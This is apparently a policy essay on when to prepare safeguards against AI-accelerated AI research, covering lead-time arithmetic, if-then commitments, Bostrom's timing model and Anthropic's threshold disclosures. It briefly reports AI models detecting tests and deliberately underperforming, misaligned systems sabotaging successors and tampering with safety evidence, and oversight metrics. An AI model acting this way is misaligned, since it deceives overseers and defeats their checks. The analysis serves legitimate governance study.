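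| How horizons grow | Growth in 18 months | Horizon at which work must start | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 6-fold | 337 hours | January 2029 |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 32-fold | 63 hours | April 2027 |
| The first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last | 96-fold | 21 hours | Early November 2026 |

In the last row, AI has already passed the horizon at which work should have started. The latest dates for starting work differ by more than two years, even though all three rows have the same safeguard, threshold and current horizon.

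These factors show only how much task length could grow before the safeguard is ready. An AI system with a 32 times longer horizon isn't 32 times as dangerous. Danger might barely change for several doublings of task length, then jump when AI masters the last difficult step of making a weapon. The danger also depends on who can use the system and how well other people can defend themselves.

### When the date is uncertain

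Nobody knows when AI will reach a given threshold, so the time left to prepare is also uncertain. A government that plans to be ready by the median date has a 50% chance of being late. The forecaster Brendan Halstead, for example, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If he is right, a measure that starts in January 2027 and takes three years has a 60% chance of arriving too late for that threshold.

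A government deciding whether to start work on a safeguard now needs to know how much waiting would raise the chance of being late. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI reaches the threshold within 18 months and a 25% chance that it does so within 30 months. A safeguard that takes 18 months to prepare has a 10% chance of being late if work starts now and a 25% chance if work starts in a year, so waiting a year adds 15 percentage points.

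Only the possible dates between 18 and 30 months from now contribute to that difference. If the threshold comes sooner, the safeguard is late either way, and if it comes later, there is time to wait. Someone certain that the threshold is six months away therefore has no more reason to start an 18-month project than someone certain it is ten years away, unless the project would still be useful after the threshold. The first person should look for a safeguard that can be ready within six months.

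A simple rule for starting now is:

p × H > C + V

- p is the extra chance of being late that comes from waiting.
- H is the harm the measure would prevent if it were ready in time.
- C is the cost of acting early.
- V is the value of what waiting would teach, such as how to design the measure better or whether anyone needs it.

The next table applies the rule to two measures that each take 18 months to put in place. One requires companies to report how much of their AI R&D they have automated. The other halts the training of more powerful models. The costs are illustrative, and each covers one additional year of the measure.

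| | Reporting | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting a year early (C) | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Value of what a year of waiting would teach (V) | About zero | $500 billion |
| Harm needed to justify starting now, if waiting adds 15 percentage points | About $670 million | $10 trillion |
| Harm needed to justify starting now, if waiting adds 1 percentage point | $10 billion | $150 trillion |

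Reporting passes the test even if the extra chance of being late is small and the harm is modest by the standards of this debate. A halt passes only if the harm is enormous. $10 trillion is a low bar for someone who thinks human extinction is a realistic possibility, but an absurdly high one for someone who expects AI accidents to resemble past industrial accidents. Two people can therefore agree about reporting but disagree about a halt without either being inconsistent.

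Waiting is also more useful before imposing a halt than before requiring reports. A government considering a halt might learn within a year that AI progress is slowing and that a halt would be pointless. It would learn much less by waiting to require reports, because the reports would contain the evidence it is waiting for. As Chan and colleagues point out, much of the data on whether an intelligence explosion is likely will exist only inside the companies automating AI R&D. A reporting rule is also easy to repeal.

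Before a halt, governments would need the legal authority to order it and ways to check that nobody was cheating. These take a long time to create but cost little compared with the halt itself, which could begin quickly once they were in place. The rule can therefore favour building the ability to halt now while leaving open whether to use it. Chan and colleagues likewise want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, since legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. But a government could abuse a badly designed power of this kind by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

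### The case for acting before the evidence is clear

People who want to wait usually assume they will recognise the right moment to stop, but Yudkowsky disputed this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017). The essay describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

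Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, yet people react more readily to alarms. Yudkowsky thinks this is because when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects signs of advanced AI to be like the smoke, always open to another interpretation. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people mostly learned that computers could play chess without general intelligence.

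Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but in 1942 he precisely controlled one in the Chicago pile. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, quoted his essay's conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or, at best, wait until it is "too late to help much".

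Later events have mostly supported the claim about ambiguous signs. METR's assessment of Anthropic is probably the most direct sign so far of AI speeding up AI research, but the redactions and Google DeepMind's contrary result make it easy to dispute. The academics who worried about looking like crackpots felt the kind of social pressure Yudkowsky described.

The historical examples are weaker support, because Yudkowsky picked technologies that arrived sooner than experts expected. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was decades away. One reader of the essay, who thought AI was further off, replied that a lack of visible signs is still weak evidence that nothing is imminent. The reader is right, and forecasters can use many weak signs to adjust their probabilities even if none is decisive.

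If we would learn little by waiting, V is small, and the rule favours acting now. This is a good argument for cheap work such as safety research, which Yudkowsky was defending in the essay. It is less convincing for expensive measures, because a government that can't tell whether the threshold is two or twenty years away might have to maintain a halt for two decades. Yudkowsky also demands that people who want to wait say what they would do and when. That is reasonable for any measure, because waiting without a schedule is hard to distinguish from procrastination.

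The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while evidence about risks emerges slowly and major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm.

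Governments can also have less warning than the measurements suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability. Companies also have more capable systems internally than they offer to the public. A government that relies on tests of public models could therefore learn of a dangerous capability only some time after it emerges.

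### What can go wrong with acting early

David Collingridge described the opposite danger in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, gives no general reason to act early or late. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could correct easily once they learned more.

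AI regulation already provides an example, since some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power to run them, which may make those thresholds less effective. The rules were reasonable when governments wrote them, but the technology changed within a few years. An easily revised threshold does little damage when this happens, but a treaty that took a decade to negotiate might be very hard to fix.

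Acting too early can also make it harder to act later. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ends. A pause that exempts national security could push AI development into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so the list is more a set of problems to solve in designing a pause than an argument against every pause.

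In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society gradually, recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, criticises policies that try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Such policies depend on a single chokepoint, so one failure can defeat them, while resilience spreads defences across society.

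Investing in resilience early wastes little even when the date is uncertain, because better hospital security or faster vaccine production would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion ever happened. Many of these defences also have long lead times, which is a reason not to wait. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

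The main weakness of resilience is that it does little about an AI company losing control of its own systems during automated research. Software updates and vaccine factories can limit the damage an escaped system does, but preventing it from sabotaging its successors requires controls inside the company.

### Committing in advance

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. If a clear sign never appears, perhaps people could agree on a somewhat arbitrary one and train themselves to respond to it.

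If-then commitments are a formal version of this idea. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop them in 2023, explains them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company or regulator commits to having certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delaying release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it could do neither, it shouldn't even keep the model.

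This commitment can appeal to people who disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon get strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later, or never, accept little more than testing. The commitment also gives a company a reason to plan backwards from the capability and hire people early enough to have the safeguards ready.

Testing directly for a dangerous capability would be slow and expensive, so companies mostly use easier tests. A model that fails an easy biology test is unlikely to be a good adviser on biological weapons. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when these tests show that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

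The lead-time condition determines how large that buffer should be. If safeguards take 18 months and horizons double every 3.6 months, companies need to act at one thirty-second of the dangerous horizon. In the earlier example that is 63 hours, which AI would reach by April 2027. Sceptics who accepted the commitment because they expected it to stay dormant for decades may not accept such an early trigger. Fast growth therefore makes if-then commitments less attractive as a compromise.

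Shortening the lead time solves much of this problem. If a company completes most of the work in advance and needs only three months to finish, horizons grow just 1.8-fold in that time, so the trigger could be about 1,100 hours instead of 63. Governments could shorten their own lead times by drafting and rehearsing emergency plans, or by using AI to speed up some of their work, as Chan and colleagues suggest. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends releasing risk-management measures before they are polished and improving them through use, as AI companies do with their products.

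Even a well-chosen trigger fails if nobody acts on it. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done or nearly done such things, and development has continued. Nobody made that commitment, and the trigger might have been a bad one, since the behaviour has not yet caused a catastrophe. The example still illustrates how people may reinterpret a trigger once AI has reached it, especially when stopping would be expensive.

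The same doubt applies to treaties. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another LessWrong post, proposes a treaty that would take effect when AI reached certain dangerous capabilities. A commenter asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Such a treaty would be less risky if the countries had already built and tested the means of stopping, and if the trigger were far enough below the dangerous level to allow for some delay.

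### The cost of delay and the best time for it

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could eventually prevent most of those deaths. If he is right, a year's delay would result in up to 62 million preventable deaths, although the true figure would be lower because new treatments take time to test and distribute. The illustrative $1 trillion cost of a halt would then be far too low.

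Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would therefore increase average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

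The choice also includes waiting for AI to become safer. The basic version of Bostrom's model treats an average of 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% risk of dying each year, although under 1% of people actually die each year. On that assumption, if launching today carries a 20% risk, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by at least about two percentage points. Long delays are unattractive if safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

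Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. In the model, progress is very rapid for the first few weeks or months, still fast for the next year or so, and slower after that as researchers run out of easy problems. For many combinations of assumptions, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before wide deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

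This conclusion matters most if the total delay is limited. For example, a company that is six months ahead of its rivals can't pause much longer than that without losing its lead. If advanced AI could help safety researchers do several years' work in those six months, a pause late in development, when that AI is available, would be worth much more than one today. The pause would also stop capabilities from advancing, which reduces the concern that AI speeds up dangerous work more than safety work.

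But Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress, with no measurements to support it. The burst depends on honest help from a system that researchers don't yet know to be safe. Chan and colleagues consider using AI to reliably oversee other AI an unsolved problem. Ord warns that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and safety tools built with its help could have the same defect.

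A late pause also requires very good timing. In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, most of the acceleration comes in the last three months. An assessment as long as METR's would take up most of that interval. The companies would also be under the most pressure to continue at that point. As Ord notes, an intelligence explosion widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, so whoever continues could win everything. In *Import AI 445* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that slowing down at the very end might make sense but is risky. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay, with superintelligence postponed until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare.

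Bostrom also models a pause whose length depends on safety tests. Developers start with no idea which of seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, is correct. They run another test each time safety work reduces the risk by a fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, so the launch date can't be fixed in advance. However, the tests in the model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk. They are also useless if the people in charge won't delay a launch after a bad result.

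The moral assumption matters even more than the timing assumptions. Someone who also cares about everyone who might live in the future would accept much longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction, as Bostrom showed in an earlier paper. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the narrower view that leaves them out as correct, or as the one he would endorse overall. Critics still read the paper as support for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent.

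### How much the explosion argument adds

Steady exponential growth is already too fast for ordinary lawmaking. During the three years that a major law might take, time horizons would grow 35-fold if they doubled every seven months, and about 1,000-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months. Neither figure depends on AI improving itself, so even a legislator who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible has good reason to start early, require regular reports and write rules that officials can update without a new law.

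The explosion argument initially changes almost nothing for very quick measures. Over three months, horizons grow about 1.8-fold whether the doubling time stays at 3.6 months or starts to shrink by 10% with each doubling. For slow measures, the difference is decisive. If the 10% pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, so no trigger would be early enough for a law that takes three years to put in place. Real growth would depart from the pattern before then, but nobody could say in advance how far horizons would grow first.

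With steady growth, a government that acts a year late can still learn from the mistake, because the next year will bring roughly the same proportional change as the last. During an intelligence explosion, the systems it wanted to regulate could be obsolete by the time it acted, and their successors might be much harder to control. Acting late would then do more harm, which strengthens the case for expensive precautions as well as cheap ones.

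The explosion argument also implies that governments need to monitor AI development inside companies, not only public releases. If AI progress continued at its present pace, governments could learn a lot by testing models when companies release them. But an intelligence explosion could be well under way inside a company before it released the models involved, so a rule that applied only to public releases might give no warning.

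Someone who expects steady growth can therefore support reporting, stronger public defences and emergency powers, yet still see little reason to limit companies' automation of AI R&D. The case for such limits depends more on the risk of an intelligence explosion, but not entirely on it. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to notice when something has gone wrong, and that could happen even if AI progress never accelerated.

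## Company triggers for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written if-then commitments about AI R&D. Each company names a level of research ability or acceleration that it can try to measure, and lists safeguards it should have in place when its models reach that level. Ideally the level is well below the one at which models become dangerous, because some safeguards take a long time to build, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

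The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues shows roughly how much time such a margin could give a company. Software progress reaches twice its starting pace after about nine and a half months and ten times its starting pace after about 17. A company that acted when the pace had doubled would therefore have about seven and a half months before it reached tenfold. With a λ of 0.7 instead of 1.40, and the same r, the company would have roughly twice as long. It might have longer in practice, because the calculation assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true anywhere. But in both versions, a safeguard that took 18 months would not be ready before the pace reached tenfold.

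### What the three companies measure

OpenAI warned in its first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, that self-improving AI could bring a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to react to (quoted in Transformer). The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
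|---|---|---|---|
| Line based on help or speed | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | "High": models help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Line based on automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
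| What follows | Security research, logging of development work, alignment tests, outside review | At High, stronger security; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, especially at the automation line, and a review of the case for safety |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

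Only OpenAI commits to halting development at one of its thresholds, and that threshold is a long way off. A company that sustained five times its 2024 rate of progress for three months would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI could act sooner if it found it had a superhuman research agent, which it could test for before any speed-up appeared.

Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially". If its capability index is still rising steadily, as it reported in October, the company is below the threshold under almost any interpretation. If the index were rising at 1.4 or 1.8 times the old pace, though, the company would have to decide what the word means when the answer affected its own research plans.

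### How Anthropic defines a doubling

The most detailed definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires three things:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
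2. Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably speed up even more.

At twice the normal pace, AI makes two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their product grows ninefold. A year at double that pace therefore multiplies the product by 81 (9 × 9), rather than 18.

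METR calls this an early-warning threshold, and the pace of AI progress could double well before AI research is fully automated. But Anthropic has no lower threshold to prompt earlier preparation. The company wrote that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to take several safety measures, none of which requires it to slow down. It plans to finish ambitious research projects on security against the best-funded attackers. It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will systematically examine Claude's behaviour, using methods that look inside the model. It will also try to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways round its own safeguards.

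Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry. Under these standards, every developer at this level should have a strong argument that even the most capable governments can't steal its models or misuse them to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence of their own safety. Such tampering is already a relevant concern because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

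Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. A risk report needs both bodies' approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. An outside reviewer must assess the report if a model has crossed the threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves.

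### From "less than a factor of 2" to a crossed threshold

Anthropic's earlier assessment, in February, had focused on full automation. In its May review, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and it asked for measures that would reveal acceleration earlier.

The August report contained such measures. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2, which appeared more powerful than the best Mythos model. The company said publicly that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

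The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

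The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate, but it was misleading about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold because readers couldn't tell that the estimate was within 2% of the threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

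Anthropic's position then changed quickly. On 26 October it filed to go public, and it amended the filing twice in the next 15 days. The table follows Zinner's account in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic or METR wrote it | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration is below twofold |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share filing | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
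| 2 November | First amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

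The last two rows are compatible, as Zinner notes. One concerns a single model, while the other depends on where Anthropic expects its research to go. The definition allows this because it covers a doubling the company either observes or expects.

If the July models did cross Anthropic's own threshold for automated research, the company took almost four months to report it, slightly longer than time horizons currently take to double. The disclosure came in a revised paragraph of a share filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

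Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The company said it was still evaluating the implications and would report more. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 of the policy was still current on 2 December.

### Why the line is hard to judge

Several models have to come out before anyone can distinguish a lasting change in the pace of progress from one unusually good model, and by then the research behind those models is months old. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators. A company can avoid the delay by judging expected progress instead, but outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and Anthropic removed forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment.

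Measurement error adds to the delay. With errors as large as METR's (a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9), an estimate would have to reach about 2.6 before Anthropic could be 95% sure that the true pace was above 2. To be equally sure that the pace was below 2, it would need an estimate under about 1.5. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. In the 17-month calculation, waiting for an estimate of 2.6 would take more than two of the seven and a half months between a twofold and a tenfold pace.

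The definition also leaves room for disagreement. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the main reason. Cotra's summary of the rule compares the present pace only with the past, but Anthropic's wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would expect today without AI.

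The second comparison gives a different answer because METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so progress is twice as fast as in the past but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to pass both tests. The definition also refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. A faster stretch within that period would raise the required pace further.

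Anthropic could therefore have used the same measurements to defend either answer in early November. Choosing a different indicator would have widened the range further. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5. But one of the private indicators from July had already implied 1.97.

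Outsiders can't settle this with public data, because the most important models may never be released. METR could place unreleased models on the trend line only because Anthropic told it when most employees gained access to them. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions meant readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The people who make the decision also have a great deal at stake. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the share filing that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Mowshowitz also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic therefore has strong reasons to conclude that it has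 not reached a point where it should stop.

But two weeks after filing to sell its shares, Anthropic did report that it had met the threshold. One reason may be that meeting it now has much milder consequences for the company than it once would have. Anthropic has to do more security work, logging and testing, and accept outside review, but it doesn't have to pause.

### The decision to drop the pause commitment

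Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did, and to delay if those safeguards weren't ready. The company dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

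Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every company that builds advanced AI. If the careful companies stop and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. According to AiNews, the original policy had also relied on governments to recognise the risks and act together as AI improved, partly because a single company might be unable to defend its models against foreign states. By 2026 Anthropic no longer thought it could count on governments to do this.

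The argument is strongest when a rival is close behind and much less careful. A pause would then delay the dangerous capability by only a few months and leave it to the less careful company. The argument is weaker if the leading companies are about equally careful, because each can use the others as a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to stop. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before that could happen, so nobody found out whether its competitors would have paused too.

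Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. It will delay development if it has built, or is about to build, an AI system that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may resume development if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

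This remaining commitment will rarely apply. For it to apply, Anthropic would need to know how far its competitors' secret research had progressed, and it admits it often won't. An intelligence explosion would make competitors' progress harder to judge, because a rival could catch up within months using models that nobody outside that rival had seen. The condition also releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

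The research organisation GovAI cautiously welcomed the change in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that honesty about a company's constraints is better than promises the company won't keep. GovAI valued the new risk reports, though they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

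GovAI's argument assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise when keeping it became difficult. If so, the promise gave the public false reassurance, and dropping it did little harm. But if there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have kept it, dropping it was a real loss, because a leading company stopping at its own threshold would have given governments a very visible warning.

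Anthropic's collective action argument would also justify continuing at almost any level of risk, as long as some competitor was more reckless. Version 3.4 limits this somewhat. If Anthropic thinks industry-wide risk is high and relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must explain how it compares with them and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally favourable response to the August document, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. Without that information and METR's access, critics would have known much less about how close the company was to its threshold. If disclosure mainly brings a company criticism, its competitors have a reason to disclose less.

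In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than the companies themselves, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

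## Proposals to control the pace before an explosion

No American law gives third parties that role yet. Most proposals to control the pace of AI R&D also depend on things that don't exist, such as agreed measurements, an agency able to judge whether a training run is safe, or a way to catch a foreign company cheating. The table sorts the main proposals by what must exist first.

| Proposal | What has to exist first | Status in December 2026 |
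|---|---|---|
| Companies report how they use AI in their own research | Agreed indicators, and an office that can interpret them | Partly in force in California and the EU, with large gaps |
| Outside evaluators work inside the companies | Trained evaluators with a right of access | Voluntary, and under way at Anthropic |
| A government can block the training of a risky model | A legal power, reliable tests and an agency to run them | Proposed |
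| Companies wait before using a new model for AI R&D | A rule about which models count, and records of how companies use them | 14 days at Anthropic, voluntarily; 60 to 90 days proposed for law |
| Companies limit the computing power they spend on AI R&D | A reliable way to count it | Proposed in California |
| Countries agree to slow down together | Ways to detect cheating | Proposed |

### Reports from inside the companies

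Reporting needs the least preparation. Chan and colleagues put it first among three priorities for policymakers, ahead of developing ways to constrain an intelligence explosion and preparing society to adapt to one. They want companies to give governments and auditors three kinds of information:

- **Whether an explosion is likely.** Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They would also report how much they lose to shortages of chips and data, long training runs and tasks that AI can't do.
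- **Whether one has started.** This covers the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress.
- **Whether people are still in control.** Companies would describe where AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees them, and any incidents.

The spending figures would fill a gap in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration.

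An earlier proposal, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), sets out 14 metrics and ranks many of them by how hard they are to collect. Counting researchers or tracking computing use is fairly easy. Checking which past errors got past human and automated review takes much more work. Governments would start with four metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of spending that goes on capital rather than staff. They would collect these confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

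Several of the metrics are meant to detect an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's staff can properly review 900 experiments a month. If the company runs 1,000, they miss 100. If AI raises the number to 3,000, they miss 2,100, even though they work just as carefully.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that nobody knows what value of these metrics would indicate too much risk. Neither company it discusses has said what figures would lead it to limit automation. Counts of past errors also arrive late. These are good reasons not to attach automatic penalties to the metrics yet, but they don't weaken the case for collecting them, since a regulator would struggle to choose a threshold without seeing the figures first.

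Existing laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act also imposes binding duties, and a voluntary code of practice offers guidance on meeting them. Those duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, and it is less clear how far they cover models used only by their developers.

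Chan and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks either don't adequately cover AI R&D inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. A company could therefore follow the rules without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. Agreeing on common indicators may be slow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover.

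Washington has relied on voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the president and six AI companies signed an accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

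Evaluators working inside the companies could check what reports leave out. Chan and colleagues compare them to federal bank examiners and to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that a law granting evaluators access would also need to specify who sees the results.

### From a request for tools to a draft law

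In a June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic called for preparations for a coordinated slowdown. Fortune (2026) described this as a call for an industry-wide pause and noted that the company was about to go public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown would work. The Council on Foreign Relations published a critique arguing that Anthropic was right to issue a warning but had understated how hard the technology would be to control.

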